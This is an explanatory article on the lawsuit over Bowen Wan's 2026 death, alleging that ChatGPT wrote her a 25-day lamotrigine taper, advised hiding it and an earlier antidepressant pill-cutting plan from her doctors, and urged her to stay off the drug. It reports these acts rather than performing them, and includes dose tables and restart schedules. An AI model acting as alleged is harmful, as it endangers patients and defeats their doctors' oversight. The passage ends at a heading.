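# The lamotrigine taper plan that ChatGPT allegedly wrote for Bowen Wan, and its alleged advice to hide it from her doctors

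## Bowen Wan's epilepsy and her use of ChatGPT up to January 2026

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had epilepsy and died in February 2026 while coming off lamotrigine, the drug she took to control her seizures. Her parents filed a lawsuit on 27 October 2026 alleging that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, wrote her a day-by-day schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days, advised her to hide it from her doctors, and encouraged her to continue when her seizures came back. No court has ruled on these allegations.

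Most of what the public knows about Wan comes from two documents, both dated 27 October. One is the complaint with which her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, opened the case, and which their lawyers, Schenk Law Firm, posted online. The other is a New York Times article by Teddy Rosenbluth, based on the newspaper's own reading of Wan's chats, more than 270,000 messages according to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. Other newsrooms have worked mainly from those two documents and the law firm's press material.

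### Epilepsy and lamotrigine

Epilepsy is a disorder in which the brain has a lasting tendency to produce seizures. During a seizure, large groups of nerve cells that normally fire independently fire in sync. The symptoms depend on where in the brain this starts and how far it spreads. In a tonic-clonic seizure, the person loses consciousness, stiffens and then jerks, usually for a minute or two. Many seizures are much less obvious. Someone having a focal seizure, which begins in one part of the brain, may stop talking mid-sentence, stare, and come round a minute later, confused and unable to account for the lost time. People often don't know they have had one, so Wan's typed descriptions of her symptoms, which make up much of the evidence in this case, may leave some seizures out.

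Doctors usually diagnose epilepsy after two seizures, more than a day apart, that had no obvious trigger such as a high fever. They then prescribe a daily drug, often for years. The drug suppresses seizures but doesn't cure the tendency to have them, so its protection fades as it leaves the body. Doctors who want to stop the drug therefore normally taper it, lowering the dose in planned steps. Roughly two in three patients stop having seizures on medication. For the rest, doctors aim to make seizures fewer and milder, because a convulsion can cause injury or drowning. In rare cases the outcome is sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), in which examiners find no other cause of death.

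Lamotrigine, also sold as Lamictal, acts on the channels that let sodium ions into a nerve cell when it fires. After each firing, a channel is briefly inactive before it can open again. Lamotrigine binds mostly to inactive channels and keeps them inactive longer. This has little effect on a cell firing at a normal rate, which has few inactive channels at any moment, but a cell firing in the rapid bursts of a seizure soon runs short of channels that can open. Dizziness, double vision and unsteadiness are common side effects, especially at high doses. Neurologists generally consider lamotrigine one of the milder seizure drugs in its effects on thinking and speech, which is relevant to the reason Wan later gave for wanting to take less of it.

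### Wan's illness

Wan came from Jiangsu province in eastern China and studied computer science at Arizona State University, according to 中国侨网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026). This Chinese report draws on the US newspaper World Journal, which in turn drew on the Times. Wan was an only child. Doctors diagnosed her epilepsy when she was 14, as Colliander reports, and medication kept it manageable for years.

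Around 2021 the medication began to fail. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism based on the lawsuit and the Times review, says Wan had seizures almost daily from about that time. She went on disability leave from Amazon and spent most of her days at home, afraid of having a seizure in public.

中国侨网 reports that a medicine Wan had taken for years stopped working and that a new one reduced her seizures to a few a month. Colliander gives the same figure and names the new drug as lamotrigine. According to the complaint, her stable dose was 400 milligrams a day. Nicholas Poolos, her neurologist at UW Medicine in Seattle, told the Times that the drug was obviously working.

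If "near-daily" seizures means about 25 a month and "a few" means about four, the new drug may have prevented about five in every six seizures. These are rough estimates from newspaper phrases, and a seizure diary would be far better, but the seizures almost certainly became less frequent. Wan was still having seizures on the full dose, so one more in January 2026 would prove little about the taper. A change in their frequency or severity would be much better evidence.

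### Three years of chats

Wan started using ChatGPT in 2023. 中国侨网, citing the Times article, reports that she asked it about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits, and that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. She told the chatbot that she saw it "as a friend" (the Times's translation).

Reports disagree on whether the weekly figure of 1,500 counts only Wan's messages or also ChatGPT's replies. According to 中国侨网, Wan sent that many herself. According to 凤凰网's *华人女工程师停用癫痫药后死亡 家属起诉OpenAI称ChatGPT指导减药* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, she and ChatGPT exchanged that many between them. The first reading fits the total of 270,000 messages read by the Times better. If the 1,500 were hers alone and each drew a reply, 2025 would account for about 156,000 messages, more than half the total. If the figure covers both sides, 2025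 accounts for only about 78,000, and Wan must have chatted even more heavily in 2023 and 2024, although her use supposedly grew.

Either way, the chats filled a good part of her day, at a time when she was off work and avoided going out. She was close to her parents, but they were in China. The number of messages doesn't quite prove that she depended on the chatbot, because a message may be only three characters long and a count doesn't measure how much weight she gave to the answers. What she did with the answers is better evidence.

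Before the lamotrigine case, Wan used ChatGPT to draft messages asking her doctor for lower doses of an antidepressant, according to Harrison Dupré, who quotes the Times. The chatbot suggested that she could "start microdosing". Wan then asked whether they could cut the pills "ourselves", without telling the doctor. ChatGPT answered "yes, you can absolutely do that" and said this was a common kind of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. Several medical professionals told the Times that they had never heard of the term. Colliander, also relying on the Times, writes that ChatGPT helped Wan get around her doctors long before her death. On this evidence, by January 2026 Wan had already raised the idea of changing a dose without telling the prescriber, and ChatGPT had endorsed it once.

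Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese. Her parents allege in the complaint that this may have made the chatbot less likely to refuse medical advice, and that OpenAI never warned users of weaker safeguards in Chinese. 中国侨网 reports the first claim only as a possibility. Anyone with access to GPT-4o, the model Wan used, could test it by asking the model the same questions in Chinese and English.

### The layoff and the interviews

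In November 2025, Amazon told Wan that it was eliminating her position. She had been on leave for about four years and was still having seizures. Her permission to work in the United States would run out in mid-February 2026 unless she found another employer.

She believed that lamotrigine was impairing her, though reports describe the worry slightly differently. Colliander writes of her speech in job interviews, while *中國籍女工程師聽ChatGPT建議自行停用癲癇藥後猝死！父母入稟起訴OpenAI* (2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (Sing Tao), mentions her thinking and her English. These may well be the same complaint, since someone searching for words in a second language during an interview will feel slow in all three.

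Lamotrigine may have been slowing her speech, since people differ in how they tolerate it and 400 milligrams a day is a substantial dose. But frequent seizures can also damage memory and the ability to find words, poor sleep and anxiety can do the same for a while, and four years away from an English-speaking workplace can't have helped. A doctor has ways to distinguish these causes, starting with a blood test for the drug. The cause mattered because if the seizures were slowing her speech, taking less lamotrigine would probably make it worse.

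The complaint alleges that ChatGPT strengthened her belief. According to 凤凰网's summary of the filing, her parents allege that it linked a lower dose to fluent speech and better interviews, and gave her high hopes of recovery. If the chats confirm this, Wan was weighing a risk she knew from experience against a benefit that ChatGPT had promoted.

中国侨网, citing the Times article, reports that Wan began by telling ChatGPT in January 2026 that she wanted to cut her lamotrigine from 400 milligrams a day to 300 to help with her job interviews. The schedules with lower doses came later, in reply to her further questions.

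### What the sources can establish

The complaint, which runs to 98 pages according to 凤凰网, presents one side's case, and the parents' lawyers chose which messages to quote. It is conclusive only about what the parents allege. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the central charge as practicing medicine without a license by designing the taper. The claim that the taper led to her death is also an allegation, and EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested it. The quotations deserve more trust than the conclusions, because OpenAI can presumably check them against its own records and any misquotation would weaken the parents' case.

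The Times review is a stronger source than the complaint for what passed between Wan and ChatGPT. According to 星島日報, the newspaper had permission to read the chats, so its reporters could count messages as well as quote them. They found at least 158 occasions on which Wan expressed worry about reducing the drug. They also reported messages that help OpenAI, which a complaint is less likely to include. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that she consult a medical professional, though in many conversations it did not. The chats can't show which pills Wan took on a given day, because the schedule was only a plan and her messages about following it are her own account.

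The Times translated Chinese messages into English, and other outlets then translated the English into their own languages. Even the Chinese-language reports apparently don't preserve the original wording. 中国侨网 and 星島日報 give what looks like the same reassurance from ChatGPT in two different Chinese phrasings, which suggests that at least one of them translated it back from English. The gist of a quotation is therefore more reliable than its exact wording, and arguments that depend on a nuance, such as whether ChatGPT wrote "must" or "should", need the original chats.

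Evidence from outside the chats comes mainly from the King County medical examiner, who gave the cause of death as SUDEP. A blood test after death put Wan's lamotrigine at about a fifth of the lowest level usually considered therapeutic. Both official findings reached the public second-hand, through the family's law firm, as 凤凰网 makes clear. Harrison Dupré writes more loosely that Wan "died of a seizure". A finding of SUDEP requires examiners to rule out other causes, but it doesn't require that anyone saw a seizure or found traces of one. The blood level indicates how much of the drug was left in her body, but it can't establish who persuaded her to take less.

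OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the death heartbreaking and said the company had removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 中国侨网 reports. He added that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent care, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical treatment. In the quoted remarks, he spoke about the product in general and neither confirmed nor disputed any message that Wan received.

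## January 2026: the 25-day schedule and the conflicting dose figures

According to EconoTimes, the complaint by Wan's parents describes a schedule that started on 16 January 2026 at her full dose of 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day and was to reach zero in about 25 days. A 25-day schedule would end on 9 or 10 February, depending on whether 16 January counts as day one. *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026) is consistent with either date, reporting that, according to the transcripts, Wan was completely off the drug by 10 February.

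The doses in this section are evidence in a lawsuit and are not safe to copy. Stopping lamotrigine without a prescriber's supervision is dangerous because it can cause seizures worse than those the drug was preventing.

An even reduction from 400 milligrams to zero over 25 days would be 16 milligrams a day. Wan is unlikely to have followed one, since standard lamotrigine tablets come in 25, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, which makes 16-milligram cuts difficult. A schedule based on those tablets would have had larger cuts, with some days at the same dose in between. The average is still useful for comparison with the doses in the press reports. At that pace, she would have been taking about 350 milligrams on 19 January and about 190 on 29 January, the day she saw her primary-care doctor.

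The plan was due to end only days before Wan's permission to work ran out, and a taper lasting several months would have ended too late for her job interviews. This may explain the 25-day schedule, although it's unclear whether she asked for a fast taper or ChatGPT offered one.

Her doctors had raised the dose much more slowly, in steps over about a year, according to 凤凰网's *患者与ChatGPT三年27万条对话* (2026), a summary of the Times review by Phoenix's technology desk. Her medical records may therefore show how often she had seizures at 150, 200 or 300 milligrams as the dose rose. Those figures would have been a far better guide to the risk of each lower dose than anything ChatGPT could offer, and her neurologist probably had them on file.

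### Who proposed going to zero

According to three reports, Wan first asked about lowering her dose rather than stopping the drug. 中国侨网 reports that she asked to go down to 300 milligrams a day, a cut of a quarter. IT之家's *ChatGPT被指教唆癫痫患者减药致其去世，OpenAI遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the Times article and the complaint, states that she asked whether she could reduce the 400 milligrams and received a plan that reached zero within a few weeks. Cara also reports that she asked about a lower dose and eventually received a schedule for coming off the drug altogether.

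According to these accounts, the zero dose first appeared in something ChatGPT wrote, but the idea may not have been ChatGPT's. 凤凰网 reports that the chatbot produced new timetables as Wan kept asking, and one of her follow-up questions may have been about stopping or tapering faster.

The message she sent just before the first schedule that ended at zero would largely show whether stopping completely was her idea or ChatGPT's. If she had written that she wanted to stop completely, ChatGPT complied with a dangerous request, and OpenAI can argue that she had already made up her mind. If she was still asking about reducing to 300 milligrams, ChatGPT turned a 100-milligram cut into a 400-milligram one, and her parents' case is much stronger.

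Law360 writes that ChatGPT "designed" the schedule, Colliander says it helped Wan taper to zero, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* says it encouraged her to reduce her medication. All three paraphrase the same lawsuit, so the different verbs are probably just the journalists' choice of words.

The evidence is better for what ChatGPT said alongside the schedules. According to 凤凰网, ChatGPT approved of Wan's idea and predicted how her language would improve as the dose fell. At first it also suggested that she consult a doctor, but over several hours of conversation it came to praise her for managing the dose herself instead.

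The predictions may have done as much harm as the doses. ChatGPT had no sound basis for them, since nobody had established that lamotrigine had caused her slowed speech. When a plan promises improvement at each lower dose, a bad day looks like a delay before the improvement. Someone with only a list of doses has less reason to continue tapering when she feels worse.

### The figures, report by report

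Four of the reports give enough detail to compare. When two of them agree, they may simply be repeating one source.

| Report | Drawn from | Starting dose | Steps in between | Length | End dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | Complaint | 400 mg a day | None given | About 25 days from 16 January | Zero |
| Cara | Complaint and Times review | Not given | None given | 25 days; off the drug by 10 February | Zero |
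| 凤凰网 | Times review | 400 mg a day | Several timetables, no doses | A few weeks | Zero |
| IT之家 | Complaint and Times review | 400 mg a day | 150 mg, as a revised lowest dose | A few weeks | Zero, later changed to 150 mg |

The schedule's length is the easiest detail to reconcile, because 25 days is about three and a half weeks, which is consistent with "a few weeks."

Some coverage leaves it unclear whether Wan was to stop the drug or only take less of it. Harrison Dupré's headline refers to a decreased dose, while the article's short description describes ChatGPT as coaching Wan to stop taking the medication. Free Press Journal mentions only a reduction. These headlines don't contradict a plan to reach zero, since tapering to zero also involves reducing the dose. The headline in the Greek newspaper Ethnos, *«Επιμένεις στα 0 mg»* (2026), quotes a message telling her, roughly, "you stick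 to 0 mg".

凤凰网 describes what seems to be the same exchange. After Wan had stopped the drug, she asked ChatGPT whether she should go back on it and taper more slowly, and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day as well. This is the best evidence that the plan went to zero, because it comes from reporters who had read all the chats, and Wan's question makes little sense unless she believed she had already stopped. If she reached zero on 9 or 10 February, the exchange took place in the last two or three days of her life.

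The figures of 400 milligrams and zero are the most reliable in the case because the parents' lawyers and the Times both took them from the chats, and numbers are less likely than phrases to change in translation. Only the complaint gives the start date of 16 January and the length of 25 days, though the length is consistent with the "few weeks" in the reports based on the Times.

### The question about 150 or 200 milligrams

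One exchange doesn't fit a steady reduction in dose. According to IT之家's summary of the complaint, Wan asked ChatGPT about her green card medical exam three days after she started reducing the drug, so around 19 January. She asked whether it would look better if her blood or medication record showed 150 milligrams rather than 200, and ChatGPT agreed that it would. The site adds that ChatGPT eventually changed the lowest dose in the plan to 150 milligrams.

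If the dose had fallen evenly, Wan would still have been taking about 350 milligrams that day. She would have reached 200 milligrams around 28 January and 150 around the end of the month.

She may have been working out which dose she would be on when a doctor examined her. The exam was still to come, and any schedule ending at zero passes through both doses. That would explain her question, but not why ChatGPT set a new lowest dose of 150 if the plan already went to zero.

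Another possibility is that steep early cuts had already brought her close to 200 milligrams. Both numbers are standard tablet strengths, so they are natural steps in a schedule. But no report gives a dose for 19 January, and halving the dose in three days would have been drastic even for this plan. If it happened, the average cut of 16 milligrams a day badly understates how abrupt the first week was.

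The dose figures are easier to explain if the target fell in steps. Suppose the plan in force on 19 January stopped at 200 milligrams, Wan then asked whether 150 would look better, ChatGPT lowered the target to 150, and a later version of the plan lowered it to zero. Including her opening request, the targets would be 300, 200, 150 and zero. That sequence matches 凤凰网's report of new timetables as she kept asking, and it would explain the change to 150.

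However, EconoTimes describes a plan beginning on 16 January that already called for zero, and IT之家 puts a plan to zero before the change to 150. Either report may have compressed a longer sequence into one sentence. The "about" in "about 25 days" is also a little odd, because a day-by-day schedule has an exact length. The wording would make sense if the lawyers had counted afterwards from Wan's first reduced dose to her first day without any. But Cara explicitly describes a 25-day schedule.

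It seems clearly more likely that ChatGPT wrote several schedules than one, because 凤凰网 explicitly reports new timetables and the change to 150 milligrams is a revision. It's much less certain that the targets fell in that order. ChatGPT may have aimed at zero from the start, added a minimum of 150 milligrams because of the exam, and later removed it.

The order affects how much can be inferred from the dates. If ChatGPT wrote a 25-day schedule on or before 16 January, then Wan reached zero almost exactly on time, which is strong evidence that she followed it closely. If the 25 days were counted afterwards, the match with 10 February was guaranteed and is not evidence that she followed a schedule. The order also affects how steep the last part of the taper was. If she had stayed at 150 milligrams until 5 February, for example, she would have had to cut 30 milligrams a day over the last five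 days, nearly double the average.

If ChatGPT revised the plan several times, it would also have repeatedly worked out new doses for a patient whose plan no doctor had approved. That would be harder to attribute to chance than a single bad answer.

### Planned, taken and reported doses

Almost every figure so far is a dose that ChatGPT planned for Wan. Press reports can confuse these with the doses she took. EconoTimes says in the line under its headline that, according to the complaint, Wan "reduced" her dose to zero, which is a claim about what she took. The body of the article says only that the plan "called for" that reduction.

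There is less evidence of the doses Wan actually took. It consists of her own messages and the low level of lamotrigine in her blood after death. The blood level can't confirm the intermediate doses.

She could have taken more or less than the plan called for. Because she was so worried about the reduction, she might well have taken an extra tablet on a bad night without mentioning it. She might also have missed doses during the spells of confusion she described after the taper began.

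A pill count could narrow this down. Cara, citing the complaint, writes that lamotrigine pills were scattered across the floor of Wan's apartment, so she hadn't run out. At the full dose she would have taken 10,000 milligrams in 25 days. An even reduction to zero would use about 5,000, leaving about 25 tablets of 200 milligrams. Comparing the number of pills left with the date and size of her last refill would show roughly how much she took in total. It wouldn't show when she took them, and tablets saved from earlier months would make the estimate inaccurate.

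Cara reports that ChatGPT told Wan before her appointment on 29 January not to mention what it called the "Lam reduction plan", and that she then declined a blood test that would have revealed her falling lamotrigine level. No doctor had ordered a reduction, so her medical record presumably still listed 400 milligrams. IT之家 reports that ChatGPT also suggested she present herself at the immigration exam as someone tapering on a doctor's orders, but doesn't report whether she did.

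In late January, Wan's prescription was for 400 milligrams, an even taper would have had her on about 190, and the figure under discussion for the immigration exam was 150. It's quite possible that 150 was mainly for the paperwork and that she never stayed at that dose for long, but IT之家 presents it as a change to the plan itself.

Wan's actual dose may have differed from her prescribed dose once before, with the antidepressant. IT之家 reports that ChatGPT advised her to accept 5-milligram tablets and cut them into quarters. If she did, she was taking 1.25 milligrams while her record showed 5, and her neurologist, Poolos, would have been judging how well the drug worked from the wrong dose. The same discrepancy was more dangerous with lamotrigine. A doctor who believed she was still on 400 milligrams could have read a run of new seizures as a sign that the drug was failing again, when it was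 more urgent to find out how much she was taking.

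## How doctors stop lamotrigine, and how the schedule compares

Doctors sometimes take people off lamotrigine, and the official minimum time for a taper is shorter than the 25 days in the schedule that ChatGPT allegedly wrote, so the plan looks almost cautious on speed alone. Its main faults were the decision to stop at all and the lack of everything that normally goes with a taper.

### Why seizures come back

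Stopping a seizure drug can bring seizures back in two ways. The simpler is that the patient loses protection as the drug leaves her body. If her epilepsy is still active, her seizures will gradually return to roughly the level they would have been without the drug, and a slow taper only delays this.

The other is a reaction to the fall in the drug level. The brain partly adapts to a drug taken for years, and if the level falls too quickly, seizures may for a while be worse than if the patient had never taken it. Doctors know this effect best from sedatives such as benzodiazepines. There is less evidence for lamotrigine, and some of it comes from the drug's prescribing label, which the manufacturer writes and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves. The label of one generic version, Northstar Rx's *LAMOTRIGINE tablets, for oral use* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, about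 two weeks before Wan's alleged taper began. It mentions two adults in studies of bipolar disorder, which the drug also treats, who had seizures shortly after stopping abruptly. Two cases are weak evidence, though bipolar patients are much less likely than epilepsy patients to have seizures for other reasons. For people with epilepsy, the 2025 label of the brand-name drug warns that stopping abruptly may make seizures more frequent, as EconoTimes notes.

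A gradual taper reduces this second risk and gives doctor and patient time to notice trouble. In an adult who takes no interacting drugs, lamotrigine's half-life is roughly 25 to 33 hours, so the blood level takes five to seven days to settle after each cut. Until then, nobody can tell how well the new dose works.

### Deciding whether to stop

Before choosing how fast to taper, a neurologist has to decide whether stopping makes sense. Guidelines recommend considering withdrawal in patients with sustained seizure freedom, with doctor and patient deciding together, according to *Non‐discontinuation of antiseizure medication in seizure‐free epilepsy patients* (Doerrfuss, Hüsing and colleagues, 2023). Two years without a seizure is a common threshold. *Video-EEG-monitoring to guide antiseizure medication withdrawal* (Dhaenens-Meyer, Schriewer and colleagues, 2023) adds people who have had a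 single seizure and face no raised risk of another, and people whose attacks may not be epileptic. No public information places Wan in any of these groups, and she was having a few seizures a month on the full dose.

Wan's opening request, to go from 400 milligrams a day to 300, was already a 25 percent cut. Ilyas‐Feldmann, Graf and colleagues (2025) counted a dose reduction of that size or larger as a form of discontinuation in *Non‐discontinuation of antiseizure medication in seizure‐free patients with epilepsy*, their study of how neurologists in Berlin advise adults who have been free of seizures for at least two years.

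Asking a neurologist about a cut to 300 milligrams was still reasonable. The label gives a usual maintenance dose of 225 to 375 milligrams a day for adults who take no drugs that change how quickly the body clears lamotrigine. If that was her situation, 400 was slightly above the usual range and 300 was well inside it. The label also ties the dose to the patient's response, so her neurologist might have tried a smaller cut, spread the doses differently over the day, or refused because she was still having seizures. The alleged plan, however, reduced the dose to zero.

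### What the withdrawal trials measured

The largest trial of withdrawal is the British Medical Research Council's, published in 1991 as *Randomised study of antiepileptic drug withdrawal in patients in remission*. It randomly assigned 1,013 people who had gone at least two years without a seizure to continue treatment or withdraw slowly. *The sense of stopping migraine prophylaxis*, a review that also covers epilepsy drugs, reports that seizures returned within two years in 41 percent of those who withdrew and 22 percent of those who continued. That is about one extra relapse for every five people who stopped. The relative risk was lower for people who had gone longer without seizures and higher for those who took more than one seizure drug or had a history of tonic-clonic seizures.

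The American Academy of Neurology reviewed the later evidence in a 2021 practice advisory by Gloss, Pargeon and colleagues, *Antiseizure Medication Withdrawal in Seizure-Free Patients*, and found only one trial of the highest quality in adults. Seizures returned in 15 percent of the patients who tapered and 7 percent of those who didn't, and the Academy concluded that tapering "possibly" raises the risk. This caution is fair because the trial had only about 160 patients, and a difference of that size could be chance.

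The same trial offers some support for Wan's hope. It was double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was still getting the drug, and those who came off it improved on several neuropsychological tests. It's therefore reasonable to think that a seizure drug can slow a person down and that stopping it can help. But these patients had been seizure-free for at least two years, and most took older drugs such as carbamazepine, which tend to affect thinking more than lamotrigine does. For someone with active epilepsy, any gain in speed has to outweigh the effects of more seizures.

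None of the percentages apply to Wan. The researchers counted people whose seizures came back after a long absence, and hers had never gone away. On the full dose she was already almost certain to have a seizure within two years, and probably within two weeks. She needed to know how many more seizures she would have if she stopped the drug, and how much worse they would be, but a trial in seizure-free people can't answer that. More recent work has the same limit. *Variation in seizure risk increases from antiseizure medication withdrawal* (Terman, Slinger and colleagues, 2023), for example, is a pooled analysis of patients with well-controlled epilepsy. Researchers would struggle to get ethical approval for a trial that took a helpful drug away from people still having seizures without replacing it.

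Her own history was a better guide, since her seizures had reportedly been almost daily before lamotrigine. Some of her improvement on the drug may have been luck, because people tend to change drugs when their epilepsy is at its worst, and some would have improved anyway. Even so, the obvious forecast for a month without lamotrigine was a return towards daily seizures, rather than the more fluent English that ChatGPT allegedly predicted.

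### The label's two weeks beside the 25 days

To stop lamotrigine, the label recommends reducing the dose in steps over at least two weeks, by about 50 percent a week, unless safety concerns require a faster withdrawal. A serious rash is the standard example of such a concern. The August 2020 Lamictal label on the FDA's website already had the same figures.

For a patient on 400 milligrams, the natural reading is a week at 200, a week at 100, and then no lamotrigine. The table compares this with the alleged plan, assuming the plan lowered the dose evenly from 16 January, because its actual steps are unknown. Neither column is a guide to follow without a prescriber.

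| Date | Fastest routine taper under the label | Alleged plan, if even |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | 200 mg a day | 400 mg a day |
| 23 January | 100 mg | about 290 mg |
| 30 January | Zero | about 175 mg |
| 6 February | Zero | about 65 mg |
| 10 February | Zero | Zero |

The label's minimum schedule totals about 2,100 milligrams of lamotrigine, and the alleged plan about 5,000. The label's wording leaves room for a longer taper, because a dose that halves every week never reaches zero. A cautious doctor might continue through 50 and 25 milligrams before stopping, which would take four weeks, close to the alleged plan's 25 days. On either reading, the plan wasn't clearly faster than the label allows. OpenAI's lawyers could fairly point this out, and it would be hard to reconcile the label with a claim that tapering over 25 days was reckless in itself.

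Two weeks is a minimum, though, and it applies to every patient who stops for any reason. Many of them take another seizure drug, because the FDA approved lamotrigine for epilepsy mainly as an addition to other drugs. The label sets a slower schedule for a planned switch from a drug such as carbamazepine to lamotrigine alone. The doctor first raises lamotrigine to its full dose, then reduces the old drug by a fifth each week over four weeks. That patient takes slightly longer to come off the old drug than Wan allegedly took to come off her only reported one, and has a full dose of another drug throughout.

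Other guidance is slower still. The 2012 epilepsy guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised tapering over at least two to three months in people who were free of seizures. For children, the American advisory suggests cuts of no more than 25 percent every 10 to 14 days. Starting at 400 milligrams, that schedule would take 30 to 42 days from the first cut to zero.

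The benefit of the extra weeks is less certain than these rules suggest. In a 1994 trial by Tennison and colleagues, doctors randomly assigned children to taper over six weeks or nine months, and the difference in relapses was not statistically significant. The children had been free of seizures for at least two years, so the result doesn't show that a fast taper would be safe for someone like Wan. But it suggests that a doctor who gave her the same plan spread over three months would have made much the same mistake.

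### What a supervised taper would have included

Lamotrigine was working for Wan, but imperfectly. In such cases, neurologists can raise the dose, add a second drug, or switch to a better one. They rarely stop the drug without replacing it. No report mentions a replacement in any version of ChatGPT's schedule, or says that Wan was taking a second seizure drug, although her full medication list isn't public.

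A supervised taper also starts with facts that Wan didn't have, normally a count of recent seizures by type and probably a lamotrigine blood level. After each dose cut, the doctor checks how the patient is doing before making the next one. Somebody at home needs to know what to watch for, but Wan's parents were in China. The patient may also get a rescue medicine for a long seizure.

With supervision, doctors sometimes withdraw seizure drugs much faster than ChatGPT's schedule did. Epilepsy monitoring units, hospital wards with continuous video and brain-wave recording, often cut drugs sharply over a few days, usually to record a seizure. Dhaenens-Meyer and colleagues studied a gentler use of such a unit in Aachen, Germany, where adults came in to stop a drug for good and the recording helped to estimate their risk of relapse. Staff in these wards expect seizures and a nurse arrives within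 moments, whereas a seizure at home may have no witness.

The plan apparently also lacked a rule for when to stop the taper. NICE's 2012 guideline called for doctors to agree on a fail-safe plan in advance, under which the patient reverses the last dose reduction and seeks medical advice if seizures recur. With such a rule, the decision doesn't depend on someone who may be confused after a seizure or who badly wants the taper to succeed. The rule would need adjusting for a patient like Wan, who was having seizures at the start. Her doctor might have set the limit at a certain number of seizures in a week, or at any seizure of a more dangerous kind.

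Setting that limit would have been difficult in 25 days. Suppose she normally had about one seizure a week. If a lower dose doubled the rate, she would still have had roughly a one in seven chance of a seizure-free week, assuming that seizures occur independently. They often come in clusters, which makes a quiet week even less informative. She could have learned almost nothing from a seizure-free week halfway through the taper, and by then she would have been due for the next cut. The schedule was within the label's limits but too fast for a patient with a few seizures a month to learn whether each dose was keeping her seizures from increasing.

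### Going back on the drug

A patient who regrets stopping lamotrigine can't always go straight back to the old dose, because starting too high or increasing too fast may raise the risk of a serious rash. Doctors therefore begin with a very small dose. According to the label, roughly 8 to 30 in every 10,000 adults who take the drug develop a serious rash. The worst forms, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, make the skin blister and peel and can be fatal. Nearly all the life-threatening cases have appeared two to eight weeks after patients began treatment.

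Patients who have been off lamotrigine long enough have to build up the dose slowly again. The label's threshold is more than five half-lives off the drug, about five to seven days for an adult on no interacting medicines. That adult would restart at 25 milligrams a day for two weeks, take 50 for the next two, and then increase the daily dose by 50 milligrams every one or two weeks. At that pace, getting back to 400 milligrams a day after a 25-day taper would take 10 to 16 weeks, and for the first four the patient would be on an eighth of her old dose or less. A neurologist could prescribe another drug that works sooner to cover that period, but only if the neurologist knew she had stopped lamotrigine.

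Wan probably hadn't reached that threshold. If she took her last dose around 9 or 10 February and died on or about 12 February, the date in the complaint, she had been off lamotrigine for two or three days, roughly two half-lives. So when she asked ChatGPT whether to go back on the drug and taper more slowly, a doctor could probably still have restarted her well above 25 milligrams. For shorter gaps, the label leaves the restarting dose to the prescriber's judgment, with more weight given to a low dose the longer the gap has lasted. Each further day at zero brought her closer to the threshold for a low restart, and ChatGPT reportedly advised her to stay at zero for another day.

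### The doctors' judgments

Nicholas Poolos, Wan's neurologist, told the Times that stopping lamotrigine would have been malpractice, which in law means care that falls below what a competent doctor would provide and that harms the patient. As a medical opinion, it means he doesn't think other doctors could reasonably have chosen to stop the drug. He objected to taking her off it at all, so a slower schedule wouldn't have addressed his objection.

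Poolos isn't a neutral witness, because he was defending a treatment he oversaw and spoke after his patient had died. But he is one of the few people who knew both Wan's seizure history and how she responded as the dose went up. The guidelines support him, since their starting point for stopping the drug is seizure freedom, and Wan was far from it. His opinion doesn't settle the legal question of whether a standard written for doctors can apply to a chatbot.

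Other doctors quoted in the Times article reached a similar view. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of the article, includes an AI-generated summary according to which doctors considered the reduction unsafe and capable of triggering seizures. This claim is weaker than Poolos's and easier to defend, because it does not require detailed knowledge of her case. Any of these doctors could have objected in January, and Poolos was the obvious one to do so, but no report suggests that he knew about the taper while it was under way.

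## Advice to keep the taper from her doctors

Poolos had questioned an odd dose request from Wan once before, for an antidepressant in May 2025, and ChatGPT allegedly helped her get around him. By the time of the taper, she had already hidden a dose from a doctor, or at least planned to, with the chatbot's approval.

### The antidepressant

According to IT之家's summary of the complaint, Wan, who was on leave from Amazon, first asked whether a new antidepressant would affect her ability to write code there. ChatGPT helped her ask Poolos for a different drug at a very low starting dose. When he asked why she needed so little, she pasted his reply into the chat. ChatGPT told her to accept the 5-milligram tablets, remember that she was getting them in order to take less, and cut them into quarters in private.

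In the messages that Harrison Dupré quotes from the Times, ChatGPT offered "microdosing", meaning a small fraction of the normal dose. Wan herself raised secrecy when she asked about cutting the pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT approved this "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and added that the method suited patients like her, "who are highly cognitively sensitive".

It's unclear whether her question came before or after the advice about the 5-milligram tablets. If it came before, the secrecy was her idea and ChatGPT worked out the details. If it came after, she was only saying outright what the chatbot had already implied.

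Harrison Dupré describes requests for lower doses of an antidepressant Wan already had, while IT之家 describes a switch to another medicine. Neither names the drug, and the 5-milligram tablet strength isn't enough to identify it, because two common antidepressants, escitalopram and vortioxetine, both come in that strength.

ChatGPT's answer had some basis in normal practice. Doctors start some patients on unusually small doses and sometimes have them split tablets, but in those cases the doctor knows what dose the patient is taking. A quarter of a 5-milligram tablet would probably have had little effect. If nothing went wrong, the episode may have taught Wan that changing a dose in secret was safe, but that would be a poor guide to what would happen with lamotrigine.

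### The green-card exam

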